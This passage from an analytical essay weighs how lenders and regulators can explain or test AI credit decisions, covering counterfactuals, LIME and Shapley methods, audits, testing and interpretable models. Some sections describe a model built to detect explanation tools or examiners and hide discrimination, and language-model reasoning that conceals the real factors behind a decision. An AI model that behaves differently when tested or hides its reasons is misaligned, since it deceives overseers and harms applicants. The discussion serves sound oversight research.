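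A small lender's problem may be its contract with the model's supplier, not computational cost. The lender can find a counterfactual explanation without inspecting the model if the supplier lets it run the model often enough. If the supplier does not, the lender needs a better contract, which it may lack the bargaining power to get. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that explanation requirements can put smaller companies at a disadvantage. But an applicant refused without explanation loses just as much whether the lender is small or large. It would be fairer to make the supplier provide what the lender needs than to excuse the lender.

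**Accepting slightly longer explanations could make them much cheaper.** Suppose a lender uses a language model that costs ten cents a run. To explain a refusal, the lender starts with a list of 100 changes that would make the applicant's record match an approved applicant's, then removes those that aren't needed for approval. Repeating this until no more can be removed can take about 5,000 runs, or €500. Going through the list once takes 100 runs and costs €10. The remaining changes would still have got her the loan, although she might not need all of them. If the law accepts a list with a few unnecessary changes, the lender saves up to €490 and the applicant loses little.

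If the cheapest useful explanation costs €500, the lender's total cost depends on how many it must give. Say the lender receives 20,000 applications a month and refuses half of them. If one in 100 refused applicants asks for an explanation, the lender pays €50,000 a month, or €2.50 per application, which it can probably recover through slightly higher charges. If it has to explain every refusal, it pays €5 million a month, or €250 per application, and might stop making small loans.

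Lawmakers could avoid that cost by requiring explanations only on request, as the GDPR's right of access already does. This would be better than letting the lender decide whose explanation is worth €500, because the lender would be most likely to refuse explanations to people who had asked for small loans, many of whom would be poor.

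## Accepting proxy explanations

Explaining decisions only on request reduces the number of explanations a lender has to give. The lender can also greatly reduce the computation each one takes by using a proxy explanation, which may not be true of the model. Claims from methods that use less computation vary in how easy they are to check against the model, and this matters a great deal for whether the law should accept them.

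### Three cheap methods

LIME, a method from 2016, fits a simple stand-in, or surrogate, to the model's behaviour around one applicant. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, set out the steps:

1. Make up a few hundred or a few thousand files that resemble the applicant's.
2. Run the model on each.
3. Give each file a weight of exp(−d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the applicant's file and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.
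4. Find the linear formula that best matches the model's results on the weighted files, with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero.
5. Report the features with the largest coefficients.

The applicant has a missed payment, an unsteady job and high debt. Five yes/no facts allow only 32 possible files, so the lender can use them all. If it weights them equally and leaves out the penalty, the best formula gives 0.75 points for a missed payment, 0.25 for an unsteady job and 0.25 for high debt, where 1 means refusal and 0 means approval. This is a decent summary of the model. But if she made the missed payment, the model would still refuse her, while the formula would give 0.5, halfway between refusal and approval. LIME normally uses a random sample of files, so chance would decide whether it predicted approval.

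The formula also depends on the choice of neighbourhood. Suppose the lender uses only her own file and the five that each differ from it in one fact. The model refuses all six, so the best formula is a constant, which gives no fact any weight. Yadav and colleagues avoid this by first searching for a nearby file with the opposite result and fitting the formula around that file.

Sampled Shapley attribution estimates Shapley values when exact ones would take too much computation. A common program, KernelSHAP, picks random sets of the applicant's facts to keep, fills in the rest from other people's records, and averages the model's results for each set. It then fits one score per fact so that the scores add up to the difference between the applicant's result and the average result for those other people. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used KernelSHAP on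 a random forest that predicts from 12 features whether someone has a high income. Each explanation took 60,000 runs of the model (1,500 sets with 40 records each) and about 2.5 seconds. The scores change somewhat each time the program runs, and they depend on whose records are used to fill in the missing facts.

A heuristic counterfactual search looks for a file with the opposite result without proving it is the closest. Yadav and colleagues' version picks random directions away from the applicant's file, takes small steps along each until the decision changes, and keeps the nearest file it finds. They started with five directions and up to 250 steps in each, so the search needed at most 1,250 runs. It can miss a closer file or fail to find any file with the opposite result.

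The lender can still run the model once to check any counterfactual it finds, but to check a coefficient, such as 0.75 for a missed payment, it has to compare the formula with the model on a large sample of files. The coefficient summarises many files, and even the best-fitting formula can give a different result from the model on some of them. Before making the comparison, the lender has to decide which files to sample and how many mismatches to tolerate.

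### Different answers to the same question

A lender that uses several methods to explain the same decision may get different explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), an early study of this problem, reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same decision, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought that the sizes of the scores given to features could not be compared between methods. They worried when methods gave different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether a fact such as a bankruptcy had counted for or against the applicant.

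Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in orders that were more opposite than alike for some defendants. Disagreement tended to be stronger on a set of German credit records with 20 features. However, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions of photographs almost identically. When the researchers asked practitioners how they chose between conflicting explanations, 86% of the answers amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or not knowing.

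One response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), was to train models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would make a lender's letters more consistent, but the methods could still agree on a wrong explanation.

Later studies help show which parts of an attribution a lender could rely on. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared Shapley rankings across models trained on Taiwanese credit card data. The rankings of the strongest and weakest features were stable, but those in the middle often changed a lot. A US lender that lists four reasons should therefore usually trust the first more than the fourth. Stability also depends on the model. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), a stability index for LIME on the German credit records was 0.79 for a random forest but 0.64 for LightGBM, which builds boosted trees.

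Patel's results are more encouraging for lenders. Patel kept the same random forest but rounded people's ages to the middle of a band before the model received them, then explained the results for the same 120 people again. Depending on the bands, the prediction changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of them. Between 45% and 94% kept the same prediction but had a large change in the Shapley score for age, meaning one bigger than 95% of the changes that came from rerunning the program. Yet the feature rankings barely changed, and the top three features typically stayed the same. Rounding would therefore usually have left a letter that named the top three reasons unchanged, but not one that quoted the scores.

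### Hiding a forbidden feature

A dishonest lender can choose whichever explanation suits it, or build a model that produces innocent-looking ones. US adverse action notices are partly meant to deter discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the notices cannot do so if a lender can give an innocuous reason for a decision based on a protected characteristic.

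The best-known attack dates from 2020, when Slack and colleagues, whose work Patel summarises, showed how to build a biased model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. The attack exploits the fact that both methods run the model on made-up files, many of which don't resemble any real person's.

Suppose a lender wants to refuse all women. Its software refuses women when a file looks real, and refuses people with missed payments when a file looks artificial. If the software recognises 98% of the files LIME generates as artificial, the applicant's sex affects only 2% of the results. The coefficient for sex is then around 0.02 instead of 1, and LIME attributes the refusal almost entirely to the missed payment.

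Other tricks are simpler. Patel also describes work by Hwang and colleagues, who found that the choice of age bands can change how important age appears to be, and noted that someone could use this to make a discriminatory model look neutral. Yadav and colleagues add that a lender could use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or train a single model to give biased decisions with innocuous explanations.

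The software that refuses women could also pass a one-run check of a counterfactual, because the changed file is artificial too. But the lender would have told a woman that a clean payment record would get her the loan. If she came back with one, the software would refuse her again, and she would have good evidence that the letter was false, whereas she could not test a coefficient this way.

### Auditing explanations afterwards

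Applicants who pool their letters to expose a dishonest lender can need an enormous number of them, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) proved in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. In their set-up, an auditor sees a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation each received, but cannot run the model. Each explanation gives a region around the person and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. The auditor wants to estimate what share of people received a rule that is wrong too often within its region.

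To test one person's rule, the auditor needs other people from the same region. If the region contains one applicant in 10,000, a pool of 10,000 letters will include about one from that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showed that the number of letters an auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of applicants in the smallest region. They also gave a method that needs close to this minimum number, so auditing is practical when the regions are large.

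The region a rule covers can be tiny when there are many features. In one constructed example, any linear rule for certain people is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than one person in a billion.

The result does not cover Shapley scores, which have no region attached, and the lower bound does not apply to data made up entirely of yes/no facts. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some explanations can be audited when the data is a table with few features. Most importantly, a regulator that can run the model can test the rule on made-up files instead of waiting for enough real applicants to turn up in a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that someone with more access to the model has to do the auditing.

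### How much one explanation reveals

Even an honest explanation may reveal little about the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) set out to prove a version of the conjecture that only simple models have useful local explanations for all their decisions. They start with all the models the lender might be using and discard those that would have given the applicant a different result. They then discard those that do not fit the explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step leaves models that are less flexible as a group, meaning less able to match randomly assigned results.

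By this test, Shapley scores are uninformative if the lender might be using a decision tree of any depth. A deep enough tree can match any results for a sample of applicants and still produce the required scores through its treatment of everyone else. Reasons that only usually hold also fail the test. Heuristic counterfactuals fail too, because a tree that has to approve one extra file can still treat any sample of other applicants in any way. An explanation passes if it gives reasons that always hold or a counterfactual that really is the closest. These explanations can be hard to compute, so fast methods do not guarantee them.

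Günther and colleagues are too pessimistic about counterfactuals when they find it hard to imagine that current local methods could be appropriate under the AI Act. Their test measures what an explanation reveals about the model's treatment of other people, but a rejected applicant may only want to know what would have got her the loan. They reply that it is hard or impossible to judge explanation methods formally by looking at each explanation in isolation. That is a fair point about how a regulator should assess a lender's system, but it doesn't justify withholding a true answer from the applicant.

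The proof about heuristic counterfactuals also assumes continuous data, in which any single file has probability zero. With five yes/no facts, the lender could be using any of about two billion rules that refuse this applicant, and one checked counterfactual rules out half of them.

Lenders can also make explanations more informative by disclosing a property of the model, as Günther and colleagues suggest. If an applicant knows that an extra bad fact never helps anyone, she can infer from a counterfactual that the lender would also approve everyone whose record is at least as good on every fact as the one the counterfactual describes.

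### Rao's impossibility claim

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that simple explanations face a more general limit. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler program that approximates the model, and measures the complexity of either by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. In the complexity gap theorem, Rao proves that if the explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a small constant, the two must give different results for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the explanation's shortest program would also compute the model, so the model's shortest program could not be longer.

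Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible error. *The Explainability Trilemma* (2026), a commentary on Rao's paper, advises regulators to choose two of the three.

The complexity gap theorem is sound, but it doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Suppose a model has 50 yes/no features, and a short rule gives the wrong result for only one of the 1.1 quadrillion possible applicants. Most people would call that error rate negligible, but Rao's bound concerns the worst-case error, which is as high for this rule as for one that is wrong about every applicant. Rao adds in the proof that the error becomes non-negligible as the gap in complexity grows, but the bound used there does not depend on the size of the gap.

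Another of Rao's theorems does concern average error. It states that for models whose results are random, even an explanation almost as long as the model will nearly always be wrong for at least a quarter of inputs. This cannot be right, because an explanation could list the correct result for 90% of the inputs and answer "refuse" for the rest, and it would be wrong for only about 5%. Much shorter explanations of a random model would do badly, but lenders train their models to find patterns.

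*The Explainability Trilemma* similarly distinguishes between matching the model on every possible input and matching it on the inputs it receives in use. A simple explanation can match the model on the inputs it receives in use, but may stop matching it if different people start applying.

Many of the explanations an applicant might receive also fall outside Rao's definition. "Your missed payment was enough for us to refuse you" does not predict the outcome for applicants without a missed payment, so it is not an approximation of the whole model. It is short and exactly true of this lender's model, and could be equally true of a far more complicated one. Rao accepts that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones. The argument is still a useful warning to lawmakers that a rule limiting both the length and the error of a description of the whole model may require something that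 does not exist.

### A language model's written reasoning

A bank that uses a large language model to decide on loans can also have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, or give reasons afterwards. Either option requires only the computation needed to generate some extra text. The result is also a proxy explanation, because nothing guarantees that the written reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

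The reasons in the letters could differ from the reasons behind the decisions if the bank trained the model on what it writes. For example, if the bank penalised the model for writing reasons that a regulator would object to, those reasons might disappear from the letters but still affect the decisions.

A language model can also decide without writing any reasoning, as it does when the bank asks for a one-word answer. A fact can therefore affect the decision without appearing in the text.

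The bank can treat the written reasons as hypotheses to test. If they include the missed payment, the bank can remove it from the file and run the model again, several times if the answers vary. A change from refusal to approval would confirm that the missed payment mattered. If the refusal stands, the reason could still be true, since the applicant's job and debt may be enough for a refusal by themselves. The bank would also have to test combinations of facts, and facts missing from the written reasons, such as her surname.

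### Whether a surrogate describes the procedure "actually applied"

The EU's Court of Justice requires controllers to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", and a surrogate is a different procedure from the model it approximates. If the lender tells the applicant that its system gives her missed payment three times as much weight as her job, it is describing LIME's formula. The lender's model may contain no such weights if it is a neural network.

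Some simplification is unavoidable because the Court also wants explanations to be concise, and the lender could use this to defend the stand-in rule. But a simplification can leave out details without adding anything false. For example, "Your missed payment, your job and your debt all counted against you" only omits how the model combines these facts. The stand-in rule "refuse if there is a missed payment" falsely implies that clearing the missed payment would have been enough.

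The lender can still use a surrogate to find an explanation. It could run LIME to pick out the facts that probably mattered, run the model to see which changes to them would have led to approval, and tell the applicant only what those runs confirmed. Everything in the letter would then be true of the model itself.

It could also be open about the surrogate and write, "We tested a simple formula on 1,000 files similar to yours, and it matched our system for 950 of them." This accurately describes the procedure used. It is unclear whether a court would accept the statement as meaningful information about the logic involved, and most applicants would not know what to do with it.

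### What a rule that accepts proxies would need

If lawmakers accepted surrogates and attributions as explanations, they would need to set a minimum fidelity and specify how to measure it. The rule "refuse if there is a missed payment" has a fidelity of 87.5% across all possible applicants. But it is wrong about all four applicants whom the lender refuses despite a clean payment record, who most need a different explanation. Lawmakers could require lenders to measure fidelity among refused applicants. Instead of limiting the average error, they could limit the share of people who receive a bad explanation, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg do in their audits. They would also need to set a minimum size for the neighbourhood. Otherwise a lender could reach perfect fidelity by shrinking it to the applicant's own file, where the rule "refuse" is always right.

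The lender should also have to name its method and settings before it makes the decisions. Yadav and colleagues warn that a firm can make discriminatory decisions look benign by choosing settings such as the number of samples, the size of the neighbourhood, the records used to fill gaps and the way ages are grouped. If the law prescribed a single method, lenders could design models to fool it. A regulator could instead approve each lender's method and check the results with a different one.

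Testing stability takes fairly little computing. The lender can repeat the calculation with new random samples and drop any reason that does not reappear. At Patel's figure of 2.5 seconds per calculation, five repeats for each of 10,000 refusals would take about 35 hours. With only 12 features, the lender could instead go through all 4,096 sets of facts in about seven seconds per refusal, which would remove the random variation for a given stock of records. Lawmakers would need this test as well as a fidelity test, because Patel found that LIME's fidelity score hardly changed even when its coefficients did. Passing the stability test would not prove an explanation true, since a false explanation can also be stable.

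Someone other than the lender should check the results. An examiner with access to the model can do this directly. For applicants, who have no access, Yadav and colleagues built a cryptographic system called ExpProof that keeps the model secret. It works in three steps:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that reveals nothing about the model but prevents the lender from swapping it later.
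2. When an applicant asks for an explanation, she and the lender each contribute a random number. These determine the files that LIME samples, so the lender cannot pick convenient ones.
3. The lender sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof that it computed both correctly with the committed model. She can check the proof without seeing the model.

In tests on tiny networks, with two layers of 16 units, and 300 sampled files per explanation, the lender needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the applicant about 0.12 seconds to check it. At that speed, proofs for 10,000 refusals would take 250 hours on a large server. Proving a counterfactual should take much less work, because the proof would cover one or two runs of the model instead of 300.

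ExpProof would stop a lender from using one model for decisions and another for explanations. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot stop a lender from training a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations. The proof shows that the lender ran LIME honestly, but LIME's explanation may still be misleading.

Lenders should also have to disclose which parts of an explanation they have checked against the model and which they have only estimated. *The Explainability Trilemma* recommends that firms document how much error they have accepted, which inputs the explanation should hold for, how they will notice if those inputs change, and what the explanation is for. This record would be useful to an examiner. A warning that the reasons she was given are approximate would help a refused applicant less, because she could not tell which were wrong. A list of changes to her application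 that the lender had run through its model would be more useful to her and much easier to check.

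## Testing behaviour instead of explaining decisions

Whatever kind of explanation a lender gives, someone has to check it against the model. A regulator could instead drop the explanations and test the model by running it on chosen or sampled applicants and judging the results. One round of tests covers a model until the lender changes it, so the amount of testing does not rise with the number of people the lender refuses.

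### What a test can measure

An examiner could measure four things about the lender's model:

- its accuracy, meaning how often its decisions turn out to be right
- its error rates by group, for example whether it wrongly refuses women more often than men
- its stability, meaning how often a trivial change, such as one more euro of income, alters the decision
- outcomes in use, meaning what happens to people once the lender relies on it

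Stability is the easiest to measure, because the examiner only has to compare two results. To measure accuracy, the examiner has to know whether each applicant would repay, and nobody knows that for refused applicants because they never get the loan. The lender could find out by approving some of the people its model rejects. If the model rejects 10,000 people a month and the lender approves a random 1% of them, it will take 30 months to collect 3,000 such cases, and the lender will lose money on those who default.

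### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an examiner tests 3,000 randomly chosen applicants and finds no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n tests, the bound is approximately 3/n, so for 3,000 tests it is about 0.1%. The formula does not depend on the lender's type of model, so it works as well for a neural network as for a scorecard.

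The bound is much weaker for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, only about 30 of the 3,000 tests will involve its members, and the bound for them is about 10%. A model that wrongly refused one in 20 of them would still have a 21% chance of passing all 30 tests. To lower the group's bound to 0.1%, the examiner would need to test about 300,000 random applicants, or 3,000 chosen from the group.

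The calculation also assumes that the examiner reports every test. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If the lender can draw a new sample after each failed attempt and report only the best result, it has about an even chance of a clean result within 14 attempts. The bound applies only to the population the examiner sampled, so if the lender starts advertising to students, the old result may not hold for them.

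### The mammography trial

Medicine has the best example of testing without explanation. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to AI-supported screening. The software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

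The software also marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University, so the radiologists knew where to look. The marks did not explain why a finding was suspicious. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the program, Transpara, as a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images. Computing guaranteed explanations for such networks is not currently feasible for images the size of a mammogram.

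Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. False alarms did not increase, since both procedures cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, the detection rates were 71.1% with AI and 60% without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Detection improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

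The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more interval cancers, which are missed at screening and found before the next one. These occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as they had set out to do, but could not show that AI reduced the number. Even with almost 106,000 women, the detection rates are based on only about 400 cancers in each group, so the small-group problem applies here too.

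These results did not require anyone to explain an individual reading. They also cover the whole procedure, including how radiologists respond to the software's marks, so they are more useful to a hospital than the software's accuracy alone. But a woman whose cancer was missed cannot learn from them why the screening missed it.

Breast screening is a favourable case. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit there and in colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI in randomised trials. Most lenders have no comparable evidence for their models.

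### Does validation matter more than explanation in medicine?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should put accuracy before explanation. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his argument before criticising it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know why lithium stabilises mood. They rely on these drugs because tests show they work. A less accurate model puts patients at risk, so London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for the risk.

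In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept that explanation methods can help people study a model in general. They doubt that these methods help with a particular patient, because a doctor often can't tell whether an individual explanation makes sense. For instance, a heat map may highlight a kidney without showing whether the model recognised the kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. They favour thorough validation instead.

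Later evidence supports their doubts. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* notes that heat maps from untrained networks can look much like those from trained ones. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, found no study that had fully validated its explanations with clinicians.

London's critics make three main replies. One is that the results of a drug trial transfer to new hospitals better than the results of testing a model. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, cite software for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed experts during training. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade. This is a strong argument for testing in more places but a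 weak one for explanation, because explaining each result would not have improved the lighting, and testers can find out whether performance transfers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of software on 115,973 cases from five screening services, and its performance held up at all five. The software found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but the test also showed that it would have recalled 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%, or between five and six extra recalls for each extra cancer.

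Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate model does not necessarily make patients healthier. Doctors may ignore or misuse a system they don't understand, so a less accurate system that they can interpret may do more good. This is a fair objection to tests that run software on old scans, but it applies much less to the Swedish trial, which measured what happened when radiologists used the software. However, the trial has not shown that fewer women died.

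The third reply is that testing and explanation can be used together. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) agree that thorough evaluation should be the default, but argue that explanations can still help developers discard an implausible model before spending years on a trial, and help clinicians notice failures afterwards. Trials can also go out of date. The Swedish trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and these results came out in January 2026, so a hospital that buys a newer version of the software has to judge whether they still apply.

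Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend. Experiments could settle part of the disagreement. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial, suggests comparing how well people perform with and without explanations while keeping the model's predictions the same. If doctors catch no more errors with explanations than without them, the case for spending computation on explanations is weak.

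Even if London is right about medicine, his argument applies poorly to credit. A missed cancer usually becomes apparent, so the Swedish researchers could count the interval cancers, but a wrongful refusal of credit does not. Cinà and colleagues also observe that the problem with the kidney mostly affects images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. A glucose level in a health record has a clear meaning that a doctor can check. A missed payment is similarly clear and checkable.

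### Paired applications and disparity tests

In credit, testing is most useful when a regulator suspects that a lender uses a forbidden criterion. The examiner submits two applications that differ in only one detail, such as the applicant's sex or a name that suggests her race. If the lender approves one and refuses the other, the changed detail must have caused the difference, provided that the system always gives the same answer for the same file. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes this as the traditional way to catch US estate agents who steer buyers of different races towards different areas. It adds that an audit in 2024 found GPT-4 steering buyers in the same way.

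Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave a language model from Google 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and location, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. The model approved both groups at the same rate. An examiner should also count the pairs in which only one application was approved, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in the approval rates.

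A paired test misses discrimination through facts it doesn't change. If a lender's model doesn't use race but penalises certain postcodes, changing the applicant's name will make no difference. Examiners therefore also compare results between groups, usually with the adverse impact ratio. If a lender approves 60% of women and 80% of men, the ratio is 0.75.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that this ratio can mislead because the groups may differ in how likely they are to repay. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) found that gaps in refusal rates between racial and ethnic groups in US mortgage data from 2018 and 2019 shrank by roughly half once it adjusted for other differences between applicants. Illegal discrimination could account for some of the remaining gaps, but so could other causes.

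Coots and colleagues used a different test on 79,251 personal loans from an online lender. If the lender prices risk correctly, it should earn about the same return from each group. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. By race, it earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to other groups. The model had overestimated the risk of lending to women, who therefore paid too much, and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Nobody could have learned this from individual letters, even truthful ones. But the test requires repayment data, so it can assess the prices of loans the lender made but not its refusals.

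US regulators are currently less interested in such disparities. The CFPB has dropped the effects test from Regulation B and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination (Venable, 2026, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, August 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). On 29 October, two organisations represented by the National Consumer Law Center sued over the changes to Regulation B (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). California's legislature has passed a bill to step up the state's enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). If a regulator accepted disparity tests in place of explanations and then ignored the disparities, applicants would lose their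 explanations and get nothing in return.

### What the refused applicant learns

Suppose the lender's model passes every test. It treats men and women alike, and its error rates are low for every group. But it refuses an applicant because her credit file contains a missed payment that belongs to someone with a similar name.

None of the tests could have caught this, because the examiner tested the model, which worked correctly on the data it received, and did not check her file. An audit of the lender's data might show that one file in 200 contains a serious error, but she would still not know whether hers did. If the lender cites a missed payment, she can reply that it was not hers, but she has nothing to dispute if the lender writes only, "Independent examiners found our system to be 97% accurate."

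She also cannot learn what to change. An examiner may know that the model is stable and fair without knowing whether steady work would have got her the loan.

A lender could run its model on altered copies of a rejected applicant's file and tell her which changes led to approval. That would help her, but it would also be a counterfactual explanation. A lender that can run thousands of tests on made-up applicants for its regulator can usually do the runs needed for her explanation too. This makes it hard to justify replacing explanations with testing on the grounds that explanations take too much computation, at least for conventional credit models.

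### Properties that must hold for everyone

Testing also has computational limits. An examiner who samples applicants can show that the lender's model rarely breaks a rule, but a regulator may want proof that it never does. For a neural network, proving that an applicant's sex never affects the result is as hard as checking a sufficient reason, because sex might matter only for some rare combination of other facts.

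A decision tree is much easier to examine. The examiner takes each pair of endpoints with opposite results and checks whether changing only an applicant's sex could move them from one to the other. A tree with 1,000 endpoints has about 500,000 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. The choice of model therefore affects what a regulator can prove by testing, as well as what a lender can explain.

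An examiner testing a neural network may have to rely on sampling, which misses rare failures. If a model fails for one applicant in 100,000, a sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including a failure. The examiner needs about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance. If software can recognise a failure, as it can in a paired test, these tests take five minutes at a millisecond each. If a person has to spend ten minutes judging each decision, the tests take 50,000 hours.

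Ordinary sampling is nearly useless for finding behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. A dishonest employee could make the model approve anyone who asks for exactly €7,313, and a random sample would probably not include that amount.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

Software can also detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and cut their pollution only during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The software that hides discrimination against women from LIME works the same way, and it would just as easily fool an examiner who used crude made-up applications.

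The remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary use. An examiner can take real files and change one detail, or submit unannounced applications. She can also pick past decisions from the lender's records and check whether the model she was given reproduces them. If the lender refused 500 women last month and the model in the examination approves them, the lender needs to explain the difference.

A system can also pass an honest test and change later. The language model in Tripathy and Buckmann's study approved both groups at the same rate, but it still carried information about race internally, and the researchers could use that information to reverse its decisions. They got similar core results with two other models, and conclude that auditing outputs alone is not enough. They are right if the bank may later retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, because either could bring out a bias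 that the test did not find. But information that a model doesn't use harms nobody, and the study did not find that the unaltered model discriminated. A sensible rule would tie each test result to one version of the model and its instructions, and require a new test whenever the bank changes either.

### The access that examiners need

An examiner can run a paired test just by submitting applications, but most other tests require the lender's cooperation. Coots and colleagues note that researchers and regulators have rarely had all the information that online lenders use to make decisions. An examiner who lacks some of it may mistake a legitimate difference in risk for discrimination, or the reverse.

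The researchers had unusually good access. The lender gave them every variable in its model, along with loan terms and repayments, but withheld its risk score, so they had to train a substitute model on the same variables and look for errors in that. They also had to use estimates of borrowers' race and sex based on names and addresses, because US lenders generally may not collect this information. A regulator that relied on testing would need legal power to obtain the model, the score and the records of past decisions, because the lender could otherwise limit what the tests found by withholding them.

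### Which purposes testing can serve

Testing is probably better than explanation at exposing discrimination. A lender can put an innocuous reason in a letter, but faking the results of well-designed paired tests on real files is harder. Testing is also the only good way to find out whether a model is accurate enough to use, and whether people are better off once a hospital or lender adopts it. US and EU device rules already rely on evidence of performance for imaging software, and a duty to explain each reading would currently add little that doctors could use.

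A clinician who has to review a recommendation independently needs more than trial results. She can learn from them how often the software is right, and perhaps for which patients it does worse, but she still has to work out whether it is wrong about the patient in front of her.

Testing cannot serve the purposes of explanation that concern a decision about one person. Explanations under US credit law are meant to help a refused applicant correct mistakes and improve her credit, and those under the GDPR are meant to help her contest the decision. To do these things, she needs to know which of her data the lender used and how they affected the result. A lawmaker could reasonably let a lender whose model had passed demanding tests give less detail in the letter explaining a refusal, but could not reasonably excuse the lender from sending one.

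## Restricting the kinds of model that may be used

Lawmakers could also keep the duty to explain as it is and bar lenders from using models that take a lot of computation to explain. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for this. Its main argument is that a second model built to explain an opaque one must be wrong about it somewhere, because if it were always right, the lender could use it in place of the opaque model. Rudin argues that it would be better to decide with a model that people can read directly.

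The argument works against surrogates but not against every explanation. Whatever model it uses, the lender can truthfully tell the applicant that clearing her missed payment and finding steady work would have got her the loan. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, since one applicant may find it easier to get a job and another to pay off debt. But the lender could address this by telling applicants about both options, without changing its model.

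### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin's stronger proposal would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The company keeps COMPAS secret, but the tool's documentation suggests that people could interpret it if it were published. A rule about the form of models would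 therefore not have made COMPAS public.

A program called CORELS found the three rules by minimising the share of mistakes on past cases plus a penalty λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, and trying every possible list could take a laptop impractically long. CORELS rules out large groups of lists at once and solved the Florida problem in under a minute. A lender that switched to such a model would still have to do a hard computation, but only when training the model, not for each refusal.

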